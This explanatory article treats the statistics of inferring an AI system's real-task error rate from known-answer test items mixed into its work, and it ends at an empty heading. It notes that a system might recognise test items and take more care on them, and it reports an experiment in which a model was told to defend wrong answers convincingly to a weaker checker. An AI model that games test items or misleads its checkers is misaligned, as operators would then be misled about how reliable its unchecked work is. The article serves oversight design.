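# Inferring Real-Task Error Rates from Performance on Known-Answer Test Items

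## What are known-answer test items, and what are they used to infer?

A known-answer test item is a question, sample or piece of work for which the tester already knows the correct answer. An operator who cannot check the output of a worker or machine can mix such items into the ordinary work and use the score on them to estimate how often the rest is wrong. Clinical laboratories, online labelling platforms and airports use versions of this method. It has become relevant to artificial intelligence because people increasingly rely on AI systems for work they cannot check.

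Suppose an AI system answers 10,000 tasks for an operator who lacks the resources to check any of the answers. The operator has mixed in 300 test items with known answers, and the system gets all 300 right. The operator would like to conclude that few of the other 10,000 answers are wrong. But a system that gets an average of one test item in 200 wrong still has about a 22% chance of getting all 300 right. The test items may also differ from the 10,000 tasks in ways the operator cannot detect from the score.

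### Error rates, scores and counts

A *real task* is an item that the operator wants done and whose correct answer the operator does not know. A *test item* is an item with a known answer, which the operator places among the real tasks and scores. N is the number of real tasks, here 10,000, and n is the number of test items, here 300. An *error* is a wrong answer to either kind of item. If more than one answer is acceptable, the operator has to decide beforehand which ones count as right. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices*, a data-labelling company's guidance to its customers, gives the example of rating the mood of a tweet, where the test should accept both "Slightly Positive" and "Highly Positive" because readers may differ.

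The *test error rate*, e_T, is the system's chance of a wrong answer on a test item, and the *real error rate*, e_R, is its chance of a wrong answer on a real task. Both are probabilities, not observed scores. In the example, the system scored 300 out of 300, whereas e_T is the chance that it would get another item wrong if the operator produced one in the same way.

Evaluators of AI systems often blur this distinction. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, generalized accuracy has wider confidence intervals because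 the estimate must account for which questions happened to be in the set. e_T is one minus generalized accuracy if "similar" means similar to the other test items, but the real tasks may not be similar to those items.

An error rate is an average, so different patterns of error can produce the same rate. NIST reports that a set of language models scored roughly 83% on each of two groups of reasoning problems. On word problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question, and their scores varied mostly between questions. On problems about the validity of logical statements, the models more often answered the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Both e_T and e_R average over the variation between items and the variation between a system's answers to the same item.

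The operator may care more about how many of these particular 10,000 answers are wrong than about e_R. If e_R is 0.5%, the expected number is 50, and if errors are independent, the actual number will fall between about 36 and 64 in 95% of batches. The count varies much more when errors share a cause, such as the system misreading one instruction that governs a thousand of the tasks. The count matters for deciding what to do with this batch, but e_R is the better guide when deciding whether to give the system next month's work.

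### Where the practice comes from

In 1946 the physician F. William Sunderman and a group of Pennsylvania pathologists surveyed laboratories across the state to find out how accurately they made some common chemical measurements. The results were discouraging. For haemoglobin, 37 were satisfactory and 35 were unsatisfactory (Doxiadis and Lehmann, 2024, *External proficiency testing exercises*). The survey grew into a programme that by 1949 had 650 participants per mailing, according to a history of the programme, *Seventy-five years of service*. About 500 of them sent back results for solutions of substances such as glucose, urea and cholesterol.

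Laboratories call known-answer testing "proficiency testing", and United States law now requires it for many kinds of medical test. According to *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024), a brochure from CMS, the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, an approved programme sends samples, usually three times a year, and grades the laboratory on five samples for each test. Staff must handle these samples as they handle patients' specimens, with the same people, equipment and number of repeat measurements, a rule that CMS's *Proficiency Testing Program Requirements* traces to statute. The rule is needed because staff know which samples are the tests, since they arrive separately with instructions and a deadline.

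Online labelling platforms try to keep workers from knowing which items are tests. *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler) describes how requesters "seed" control items, which have known answers, among target items, which don't, without telling workers which are which. Its simplest case is reCAPTCHA, the web test in which each user answered one control item and one target item. *Crowdsourcing Gold-HIT Creation at Scale* (Abraham, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) calls such items "Gold HITs" (human intelligence tasks with known answers) and describes them as common in industrial crowdsourcing. Appen inserts them at random throughout each job on its platform. The company recommends 50 to 100 per job and tells customers that contributors should ideally behave exactly the same on test questions as on the regular data.

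Liu and colleagues also describe a two-stage calculation that resembles the one the operator needs. The requester first estimates each worker's bias or reliability from the control items, then uses the estimate to interpret that worker's answers on the targets. However, several workers answer each target, and the control items serve to help combine their answers well. For this method, Liu and colleagues give a rule of thumb that minimises the error of the combined estimate: the number of control items should be about the square root of a worker's total load. The rule does not give the number of items needed to show that one system rarely errs.

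Threat image projection is software that tests airport screeners by inserting prerecorded images of bombs, guns and knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags and recording whether the screeners report them. Screeners know they will be tested, but not when. Schwaninger and Wales note in *One year later* that the principle is older than airport screening, citing the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 remarks on radar monitors and industrial inspection. By 2000 the US Federal Aviation Administration was preparing to judge airport security teams by these records, which, according to Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000), staff would download to a Zip disk every three months. Many airports worldwide now use the method. Since every projected image contains a threat, the records measure how often screeners miss threats but not how often they stop harmless bags.

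In all these settings, the score is used mainly to judge whoever did the work. For example, a platform removes a careless contributor, and a regulator can order a laboratory to stop testing. The operator with 10,000 unchecked answers also wants to estimate how many of those answers are wrong.

### When the checker is weaker than the system

An operator with a reliable checker and enough money would not need test items, since the checker could review the real answers or a sample of them. Reviewing answers this way becomes difficult when the available checkers, human or machine, are less capable than the system they are checking, because their approval may then have little to do with whether an answer is right.

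In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this case about alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They separate crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria. Fuzziness alone is harmless, because people can judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as recognising a picture of a bus, without being able to define the criteria easily. Fuzzy tasks cause trouble when human judgement of them is also systematically wrong. One example is deciding how much evidence an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model provides about whether a much more capable system is secretly pursuing its own goals.

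On such tasks, they argue, training a system on human approval can make approval a worse guide to correctness, because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. The system may also make mistakes unlike any a human colleague would make, which reviewers have no practice in spotting. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the flaw. This argument concerns where errors will collect. It doesn't estimate how common they are, and it doesn't apply to the many ordinary tasks that reviewers judge well.

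In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had one language model defend an answer while a second challenged it and then accepted or rejected it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended and the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 checked, answers accepted without revision on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, were right 84.2% of the time, against 52.2% for the rest. The pattern reversed on the harder Humanity's Last Exam, where accepted answers were right only 15.2% of the time, 7.1 percentage points less often than the others. The paper's explanation is that Haiku challenged what it only vaguely recognised and accepted what it could not evaluate at all.

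A weaker checker can therefore still be useful in some cases. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) reports a harsher trial with the same two models, in which Sonnet was instructed to defend an answer it knew was wrong. Even when the researchers also told Sonnet that its checker was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, Haiku rejected 180 of 198 wrong answers. But these were again GPQA questions, and Haiku knew enough about them to ask Sonnet difficult questions. An operator with 10,000 unchecked tasks does not know whether they resemble GPQA or Humanity's Last Exam in this respect.

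Measuring the gap in accuracy between accepted and other answers requires known answers. Sedoc and colleagues describe the collapse of this gap as a warning that requires no ground truth, but this seems mistaken, because they calculate the gap from the accuracy of each group. Known answers are also needed to measure "false trust", which *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) defines as the share of answers judged correct that are in fact wrong.

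Human experts can also approve many wrong answers. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI judges for teaching videos, experts reviewed AI outputs into which the researchers had planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. If reviewers with those rates checked 10,000 answers, 500 of them wrong, they would flag 1,170, of which 220 would be wrong, and approve 8,830, of which 280 would be wrong. The error rate among approved answers would be about 3.2%, down from 5% before review. The operator could not work out this reduction without the planted errors.

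### Where known answers come from

Test items for hard tasks must be hard themselves, but someone must still be sure of the answers. One way to achieve this is to use problems that people have already solved. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after a model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, so that the model cannot recall the result. Similarly, *CAP/ACMG proficiency testing for biochemical genetics laboratories* describes a programme in which most specimens came from patients whose diagnoses were already confirmed.

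Another way to get known answers is to pay experts for them. An operator who cannot afford expert review of 10,000 answers may be able to afford it for 300. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets in which experts either validated a long solution or marked the specific errors in it. The datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that a specialist can judge easily and a non-specialist cannot. The non-specialist stands in for a human checker whose real task is too hard to judge, and the specialist supplies the answer key, which is only as accurate as the specialist's judgment.

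The operator can also start from the answer and construct the question. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, and whoever does it already knows the factors of the product. The genetics programme occasionally did something similar by adding compounds to a specimen to mimic a metabolic disorder. Several reference laboratories tested the programme's specimens before it sent them out. This was a sensible precaution, since a constructed item may not have the answer its maker intended.

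When the system's job is to find flaws, in computer code or in an argument, the operator can make a test item by planting a flaw in sound work. The errors in *EduPanel* were planted this way, and so, in effect, are the bombs in the X-ray images. The operator knows that the planted flaw is present but does not know that it is the only one. A system that reports a different flaw may therefore be right, and scoring it as wrong would overstate e_T.

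### From the test score to the real tasks

The operator's inference has two steps. The first is to work out how large e_T, the system's chance of error on such items, could still be after 300 right answers out of 300. This is a standard problem in statistics. If the operator drew the items at random and scored them correctly, the remaining uncertainty comes from chance in which items were drawn, and it shrinks at a known rate as n grows.

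The second step, inferring e_R from e_T, carries most of the risk. It is sound if test items and real tasks are *exchangeable*, which roughly means that swapping some of one for some of the other would not change the pattern of errors. The score alone does not establish this. The 300 items may have been easier, because problems that somebody has solved tend to be easier than problems nobody has. The system may also have been able to tell them apart from the real tasks and taken more care over them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, raise the same worry about airport screeners, who might spot a projected bomb because the image looks artificial. The screeners' record would then no longer measure how well they detect real bombs.

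A system could make no errors on any test item and still err on 5% of the real tasks. The operator would then see a perfect score despite 500 wrong answers on the real tasks, and raising n from 300 to 3,000 would only make the operator more confident of the wrong conclusion. The operator cannot detect this by comparing e_T with e_R, because measuring e_R requires the correct answers to the real tasks. Bowkis and colleagues meet the same obstacle when they ask whether training on easy-to-check tasks carries over to hard ones. Nobody can measure the carry-over directly without a way to evaluate performance on the hard task.

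## How many test items does a given error bound need?

At 95% confidence, an operator needs 299 test items without a single error to conclude that e_T, the system's chance of error on such items, is below 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 error-free items. These figures assume that the operator fixed the number of items in advance, drew them at random from one pool and graded them correctly. They also assume that errors are independent, which may not hold when items share a source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that a model's score on 100 maths problems varied about three and a half times as much when the problems were variants of ten templates as when each had its own template. The figures bound only e_T and do not depend on how the system performs on the real tasks.

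### A perfect score

A system that errs with probability e gets one item right with probability 1 − e, and n independent items all right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 5%, the chance of getting all 300 items right on a 300-item test is about one in five million. If e is 0.5%, the chance is 22%. A perfect score on this test therefore nearly rules out a 5% error rate but is only weak evidence against a 0.5% rate.

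An *upper confidence bound* draws the line at a chosen probability, alpha, which is usually 5%. After a clean run, it is the error rate at which such a run would have exactly that probability:

(1 − e)^n = alpha, so e = 1 − alpha^(1/n)

With an alpha of 0.05, a clean run on 300 items gives a bound of 0.99%. If e_T is higher than that, a clean run happens less than 5% of the time, so this method rarely gives a bound that is too low. The 95% confidence level describes how often the method works over many repetitions, not the probability that this particular system's e_T is below 0.99%.

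The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e when e is small. Doctors know this shortcut as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons at a time when some were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. Drug-safety staff apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Such overestimates are to be expected when an upper bound is used as an estimate.

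The exact formula gives these numbers of items, all of which the system must get right:

| Upper bound on e_T | Items at 95% confidence | Items at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more test items, while a tenfold lower error bound takes about ten times as many.

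The confidence and reliability percentages are easy to mix up. In *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army Research Laboratory guide for statisticians, Collins (2010) tells an imagined client who wants 90% confidence in 95% reliability that this takes 29 runs with no failures or 46 with one. Those numbers are for 95% confidence in 90% reliability. The client's request would take 45 runs with no failures.

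### When the system makes some errors

The exact method for any number of errors dates from a 1934 paper by Clopper and Pearson. Suppose the system makes k errors on n items. The operator raises e until the chance of seeing k errors or fewer has fallen to alpha:

sum, for j from 0 to k, of C(n, j) × e^j × (1 − e)^(n − j) = alpha

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n items went wrong. With no errors, only the first term remains and the equation is the one above. With errors, the solution is less simple, but Collins shows that it equals one minus the alpha quantile of a beta distribution with parameters n − k and k + 1. Ordinary statistical software can compute this in one line.

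For 300 items and 95% confidence, the results are as follows. The last column gives the bound from the usual normal approximation, for comparison.

| Errors in 300 | Observed rate | Exact upper bound | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.99% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.33% | 1.57% | 0.88% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 2.08% | 1.44% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 2.56% | 1.94% |
| 5 | 1.67% | 3.47% | 2.88% |

So one mistake doesn't make the test useless. It raises the bound by a little over half a percentage point.

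These bounds are one-sided because the operator wants to know only how bad the system might be. Many programs default to a two-sided interval, which puts half of alpha at each end. This makes the upper limit higher, at 1.22% for 300 clean items. *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events* (McGrath and Burke, 2024) uses a two-sided interval, so its exact upper limit for no events in 100 trials is 3.62%, while the one-sided formula gives 2.95%.

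### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars for language-model evaluations rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results roughly follow a normal distribution. The analyst takes the observed error rate, p, on n test items and estimates its standard error as the square root of p(1 − p)/n. The upper bound is p plus 1.645 standard errors for a one-sided 95% bound, or 1.96 for a two-sided one. If the system made no errors, p and the standard error are both zero, so the bound is also zero, as if a clean run proved that the system never errs.

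Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found such zero-width intervals when they applied the method to real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark and a 15-question mathematics competition. They also used simulations to measure how often the method's intervals contain the true accuracy, drawing 100 accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulating 200 evaluations for each at several sizes. With 100 questions, 92.5% of the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy.

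That modest shortfall is an average over all accuracies, and it can be larger at the extreme, where the operator's case lies. If e_T is 0.5%, the normal bound from 300 items is too low whenever the run has no errors. This happens 22% of the time, though the bound should be too low at most 5% of the time. The table also shows the absurd result that the normal bound after one error is lower than the exact bound after none.

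Adding items doesn't fix this by itself, because a run of 3,000 items with no errors also gets a bound of zero. The number of errors matters rather than the number of items. *Confidence intervals*, a page of NIST's engineering statistics handbook, warns against the normal approximation when failures are few as well as when samples are small.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend replacing it with either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson score interval, an approximation that is much more accurate for error rates near zero. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary. Their advice suits someone who wants error bars that are right about 95% of the time on average. An operator deciding whether to trust a system has reason to prefer the exact bound, because its failure rate stays below 5% for every value of e_T. The Wilson bound can fail more often. After 300 clean items, the one-sided Wilson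 bound is 0.89%, but a system with an e_T of 0.9% produces a clean run 6.6% of the time, and the bound is then too low.

### How often a good system passes

A test strict enough to reject bad systems can still be a poor test if it also rejects good ones. Suppose the operator accepts a system only if it gets all 299 items right. A system with an e_T of 1%, the limit, passes about 5% of the time, as intended. But a system with an e_T of 0.5% passes only about 22% of the time, and one with an e_T of 0.1% passes about 74% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system would need an e_T of about 0.035%, roughly one twenty-eighth of the limit.

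Failing a zero-error test is therefore weak evidence that a system exceeds the limit. The operator can make the test fairer by using more items and allowing some errors. Each of the following tests supports the same conclusion at 95% confidence, that e_T is below 1%:

| Items | Errors allowed | Chance of passing if e_T is 0.5% | Chance of passing if e_T is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
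| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 57% | over 99.9% |

The choice of test depends on how good the operator expects the system to be. If e_T is probably around 0.1%, the 174 extra items in the second row are worth adding. If e_T is probably around 0.5%, even 1,049 items give little better than an even chance of passing, and the operator may prefer a looser limit.

Measuring e_T takes more items than showing that it is small. McGrath and Burke calculate how many trials are needed to estimate the probability of a rare event to within 40% of its value, again at 95% confidence. For a probability of 1%, about 2,400 trials are needed by the normal approximation and 3,300 by the exact method. That is eight to eleven times the 299 items, all answered without error, that would show the probability is below 1%.

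### The Bayesian version

Someone who wants to say that e_T is *probably* below 1% needs a starting opinion about e_T for the test results to revise. Bayesian statistics calls this a prior. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every error rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After n items and k errors, the revised opinion is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and after a clean run its 95% point is

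e = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

This is the earlier formula with one extra item. For 300 clean items it again gives 0.99%, but now this means that, given the prior and the results, there is a 95% probability that e_T is below 0.99%. People often wrongly interpret a confidence bound this way. The same distribution has a mean of 1/302, or 0.33%, which is the probability that the system would get the next test item wrong.

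How closely the two methods agree depends on the prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the prior matters when no failures have been observed. They consider a new X-ray contrast agent given to 167 patients without a serious reaction. With a uniform prior, the 95% point for the reaction rate is 1.8%. Other priors that statisticians regard as neutral give lower values, and some members of the same family give values arbitrarily close to zero. A prior based on the old agent's known risk of 0.15% gives 0.11%. For the operator's 300 error-free items, the widely used Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100% than the uniform prior does, gives 0.64% instead of the uniform prior's 0.99%.

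Winkler and colleagues conclude that people should state their actual beliefs before testing. They point out that the uniform prior gives even odds to a failure rate above 50%, which is absurd for most things worth testing. Their advice is good for a drug that resembles an older one, but it is harder to follow for a new AI system on tasks that nobody can check, because a favourable prior may assume much of what the test was meant to establish. An operator who reports the uniform-prior result at least avoids building optimism into it.

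Their other warning, which applies to confidence bounds too, is that a cautiously high estimate of one quantity can lead to an underestimate of another. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than about 0.023%. Using that upper bound in the calculation gave a 1.8% probability that she had the disorder, while their own best estimate of the rate, which was lower, gave 5.3%. A bound on e_T is therefore a poor substitute for its mean when the next step is to calculate an expected loss.

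### Checking the score as it comes in

All the confidence bounds so far require the operator to choose n before seeing any results. In practice, results arrive one at a time, and the operator may be tempted to stop when the score looks good. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes choosing the sample size this way as a well-known form of "p-hacking".

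Suppose the operator plans a 299-item test and the system makes one error. The table above shows that one error in 473 items would be acceptable, so the operator runs 174 more. If a second error turns up, the operator extends the test to 628 items, where two errors are acceptable. If the system's e_T is exactly 1%, each of these tests would pass it at most 5% of the time when planned in advance, but using them in sequence, each after the previous one fails, raises the chance of passing to 9.3%. An operator willing to continue without limit would, with probability one, eventually get a bound below 1% for such a system.

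Looking at the score does no harm if it cannot affect when the test stops. But testing many versions of a system with a test sized for one does as much damage as moving the stopping point. If a developer submits 20 versions, each with an e_T of 1%, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will get 299 out of 299. Requiring each version to get 597 out of 597 would bring that chance back down to 5%.

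An operator who wants to be free to stop testing at any time can use a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all correct at once with probability at least 95%. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to the 1960s and proves that this property is equivalent to being valid under every stopping rule. The operator can therefore stop for any reason, including a good score or an exhausted budget, without losing the 95% guarantee.

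*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) sets out the general form of one construction, which resembles betting. For each possible error rate e, a hypothetical gambler starts with one dollar and bets against e at odds that would be fair if e were the true rate. If e is true, the gambler's expected wealth never rises above a dollar, and the chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. Because that limit covers the whole history of the bet, the operator can check at any time and discard every rate against which the gambler has reached 20 dollars.

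The tightness of the bounds depends on how the gambler bets. Suppose the gambler bets half the dollar on the system never making an error and spreads the other half over error rates averaging about 1% (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 100). After 300 items with no errors, the upper bound is 1.15%, compared with 0.99% for a test of fixed length. After one error in 300, the first half of the dollar is lost and the bound is 2.4%, compared with 1.57% for the fixed-length test. With no errors, reaching a bound of 1% takes 347 items instead of 299, so the freedom to stop at any time requires 48 more items.

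In the more general problems that Howard and colleagues study, a confidence sequence gives intervals less than twice as wide as the ordinary one. Not every confidence sequence would suit the operator, though. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) distinguishes sequences valid for any sample size from "asymptotic" ones, the counterparts of intervals based on the central limit theorem. With few or no errors, asymptotic sequences may have the same problems as the normal approximation.

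### Dividing the work between test items and real tasks

Every test item takes effort that could have gone into a real task. Liu and colleagues derived their square-root rule by analyzing this trade-off for crowdsourced estimates of quantities such as prices. In their basic model, each answer is the true value plus the worker's personal bias plus random noise. Each worker answers ℓ items, including k control items that the requester uses to estimate and remove the bias.

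The expected squared error of the combined estimates is then proportional to (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k). Adding control items lowers the numerator, because the bias is estimated more precisely, but it also lowers the denominator, because fewer answers remain for the target items. For a worker who answers 100 items, the best k is nine, close to the square root of ℓ. Using either one control item or 50 would make the squared error about two-thirds larger. If workers differ in noise as well as bias, the best k rises to about the square root of 3ℓ.

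A second method estimates biases and true values together, so it also uses workers' agreement on the target items to estimate their biases. It needs fewer control items, about ℓ (the number of items per worker) divided by the square root of the number of targets. With 50 items per worker and 100 targets, it needs about five. But this method relies heavily on the model being right. In a simulation with biased workers, an algorithm that assumed no bias needed almost half of all items to be controls, and it still did worse than the simpler method.

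They also tried both methods on real data: 155 students' estimates of the prices of 80 household items, and 386 people's predictions of the point differences in 245 American football games. The predicted number of control items closely matched the best number for football. It was somewhat too low for prices, but the loss of accuracy was small. One of the paper's reviewers objected that the model assumes an even division of work, which real crowds don't have, and asked about categorical answers. Liu and colleagues replied that the results should extend to uneven workloads, and that they had since found that the square-root rule holds for a standard model of categorical answers when the requester uses the simpler method.

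An operator who applied this rule to a total of 10,300 items would use 100 test items, and a clean run on those shows only that e_T is below 2.95%. The number of test items needed depends on the desired bound and the confidence level, not on the number of real tasks, although the number of real tasks does affect how many errors the batch may contain. A 1% bound takes 299 clean test items whether the operator has 700 real tasks or 10,000. Testing makes up 30% of the system's work in the first case and 3% in the second.

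## What justifies carrying the bound over to the real tasks?

If there are no errors on 300 test items, e_T is limited to 0.99%. A limit of about the same size holds for the real tasks if errors on the two kinds of item are exchangeable. The operator can ensure exchangeability by choosing at random which items to check. Mixing separately prepared test items into the work doesn't ensure it, no matter how thoroughly they are mixed.

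### Exchangeable errors

Let E_i be 1 if the answer to item i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a list of random quantities exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. For m answers this means that

P(E_1 = a_1, …, E_m = a_m) = P(E_1 = a_σ(1), …, E_m = a_σ(m))

for every pattern a of zeros and ones and every reordering σ. The probability of a pattern then depends only on how many ones it contains, not on where they are.

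Suppose there are four items, two tests followed by two real tasks, and exactly one answer is wrong, with each equally likely to be the wrong one. If 1 marks a wrong answer and 0 a right one, the patterns 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 each have probability 1/4. Reordering a pattern doesn't change its probability, so the errors are exchangeable. Now suppose the test answers are always right and exactly one of the two real answers is wrong, with each equally likely. The patterns 0010 and 0001 then each have probability 1/2. Swapping items 1 and 3 turns 0010 into 1000, which has probability 0, so these errors are not exchangeable.

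Errors that are independent and equally likely are always exchangeable, as *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) points out, but exchangeable errors need not be independent. In the first example above, a wrong answer to item 1 guarantees that the other three are right. Errors can also be exchangeable when they share a cause. Suppose a misread instruction makes all four answers wrong 10% of the time, and all four are right otherwise. Knowing one outcome then reveals the rest, but reordering the items doesn't change the probability of any pattern of errors.

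The items also don't have to be equally difficult. Suppose the system gets one of the four questions wrong 40% of the time and never errs on the other three. If the operator picks the two test questions at random, the hard question is equally likely to land in each of the four roles, so each role has a 10% chance of an error and the errors are exchangeable across roles. The errors would not be exchangeable if the operator had picked the tests based on difficulty or anything correlated with it.

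### Counting the wrong answers in a batch

Suppose K of the N + n answers are wrong. If errors are exchangeable, all arrangements of those K errors are equally likely, so the test items might as well be a random set of n items from the batch. There are C(N + n, n) such sets, and C(N + n − K, n) of them avoid every wrong answer. The chance that no test item is hit is therefore

C(N + n − K, n) / C(N + n, n)

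With four items, two tests and one error, this is 3/6, or one half.

In the running example, the chance of a clean run is 5.13% if 100 of the 10,300 answers are wrong and 4.98% if 101 are. The 95% upper confidence bound after a clean run is therefore 100 wrong answers, all of them among the real tasks.

This bound is 1% of the real tasks, almost the same as the binomial limit, but it applies to the actual number of errors in this batch, not an underlying rate. It also doesn't require errors to be independent. If the system misreads an instruction that governs 1,000 of the 10,300 items, about 29 of the 300 randomly chosen test items will be affected.

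Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, needed the same calculation for checking vote counts in a sample of precincts after an election. They wanted officials to be able to do it on a pocket calculator, and one of their approximations, in the notation used here, is

K ≈ (N + n − (n − 1)/2) × (1 − 0.05^(1/n))

For the running example, it gives 100.9, which agrees with the exact answer of 101, the smallest number of errors the tests would catch 95% of the time.

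As with the binomial bound, batch size hardly affects the bound on the *proportion* of errors. With 700 real tasks instead of 10,000, 300 test items answered without error give an upper bound of eight wrong answers, or 1.1%.

If the system makes one error on the test items, the operator adds the probabilities of zero errors and one error, as in the binomial case. One error in 300 test items raises the limit from 100 wrong answers to about 160. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives a quick way to compute exact two-sided intervals with the smallest possible average size.

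### Rare errors and costly errors

Batch size matters a great deal when the aim is to catch a fixed *number* of errors. The chances below are for a batch of 10,300 answers with 300 tests.

| Wrong answers in the batch | Chance that at least one falls on a test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 52% |
| 50 | 77% |
| 100 | 95% |

Ten wrong answers would probably go unnoticed. Aslam and colleagues give similar figures for 500 precincts. Finding at least one corrupted precinct with 95% confidence takes 129 checks if ten are corrupted and 475 if only one is.

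The operator would need to mix 190,000 test items with the 10,000 real tasks to have a 95% chance that a single error in the batch falls on a test item. Catching that error would not prevent any harm, because all the real answers would then be right. Test items can show that a system errs often enough to matter, but not which real answers are wrong.

Test items are a poor safeguard when a single error is very costly. *Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution* (Ferradini, Sandfuchs et al., 2025) suggests choosing an acceptable probability of failure from the cost of failure, as engineers do for bridges and nuclear reactors. Suppose each wrong answer costs $1 million and the operator can accept an expected loss of $10,000 per batch of 10,000 answers. Then the real-task error rate e_R must be at most one in a million, and the operator would need about three million test items answered without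 an error to show this. The operator would do better to check every answer that could cause such a loss, or to arrange the work so that one wrong answer can't do so much damage.

### Random placement and random selection

The calculations above assume that the test items and the real tasks are exchangeable, and the operator in the running example has not yet done anything to ensure that they are. The operator shuffled the 300 test items into the 10,000 real tasks, but the test items came from somewhere else.

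Suppose the test items are all problems that people have already solved, and the system gets these right but errs on 5% of the real tasks. According to the hypergeometric formula, a batch with 500 errors has about one chance in four million of showing no errors on the test items. In fact this happens however the batch is shuffled, because the system gets all the test items right.

The formula is valid only if errors are exchangeable between test and real items, but the shuffle only makes them exchangeable between positions in the batch. Suppose a batch has four questions, where A and B are solved problems used as test items, C and D are unsolved, and the system gets C wrong. After a shuffle, C is equally likely to be in any position, but it is never a test item. If the operator instead draws two of the four questions at random and checks those, C is one of them half the time.

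Shuffling the test items in with the real tasks is still worth doing. If a system gets worse towards the end of a long session, tests placed at the beginning won't detect the decline. Shuffling also prevents the system from using an item's position as a clue to whether it is a test.

With random selection, the operator puts all the tasks in one pool, draws 300 by lot and only then obtains their correct answers, perhaps by paying experts. The draw itself makes the sampled and unsampled tasks exchangeable, whatever the tasks are like and however the errors are spread among them. In the election setting of Aslam and colleagues, this holds even against an adversary, because officials draw the sample after any tampering. The operator can also draw before the system answers, as long as the system cannot learn which tasks were drawn. Either way, the method takes a lot of work, because someone has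 to find the correct answers to tasks that weren't chosen for being easy to answer.

That cost may tempt an operator to replace tasks that the experts can't settle. Suppose there are 12 of these among the 300 tasks drawn, and the operator swaps them for 12 that the experts can settle. The sample is then no longer random, and the system may well err most on the tasks that were removed. A safe alternative is to count all 12 as errors. If the other 288 answers are right, the upper bound is then about 6.4%, compared with 1% if all 300 were right.

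Random placement of separately prepared tests does work in at least one field, blind quantum computing, where a client has a remote server run a quantum computation without revealing what it is. In *Unconditionally verifiable blind computation* (2012), Fitzsimons and Kashefi have the client hide "traps", qubits whose measurement results the client can predict, at random positions among the others. *Where to Hide the Traps* (2026) explains that the server cannot tell which qubits carry the computation, so any deviation from its instructions risks disturbing a trap.

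A single trap among M qubits gives a weak guarantee. If the output is classical, the client may still accept a wrong result with probability up to 1 − 1/M. This matches the hypergeometric formula, in which one test item among M has a 1/M chance of landing on a single error. Fitzsimons and Kashefi strengthen the guarantee with more traps and error-correcting encodings.

The analogy with AI systems is limited. The traps are meant to detect interference by the server, and the laws of physics prevent the server from avoiding the traps when it interferes. An AI system also makes unintentional mistakes, which depend on how hard the item is. Even if it cannot distinguish test items from real tasks, it may make fewer mistakes on the test items because they are easier.

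### Before and after a pass

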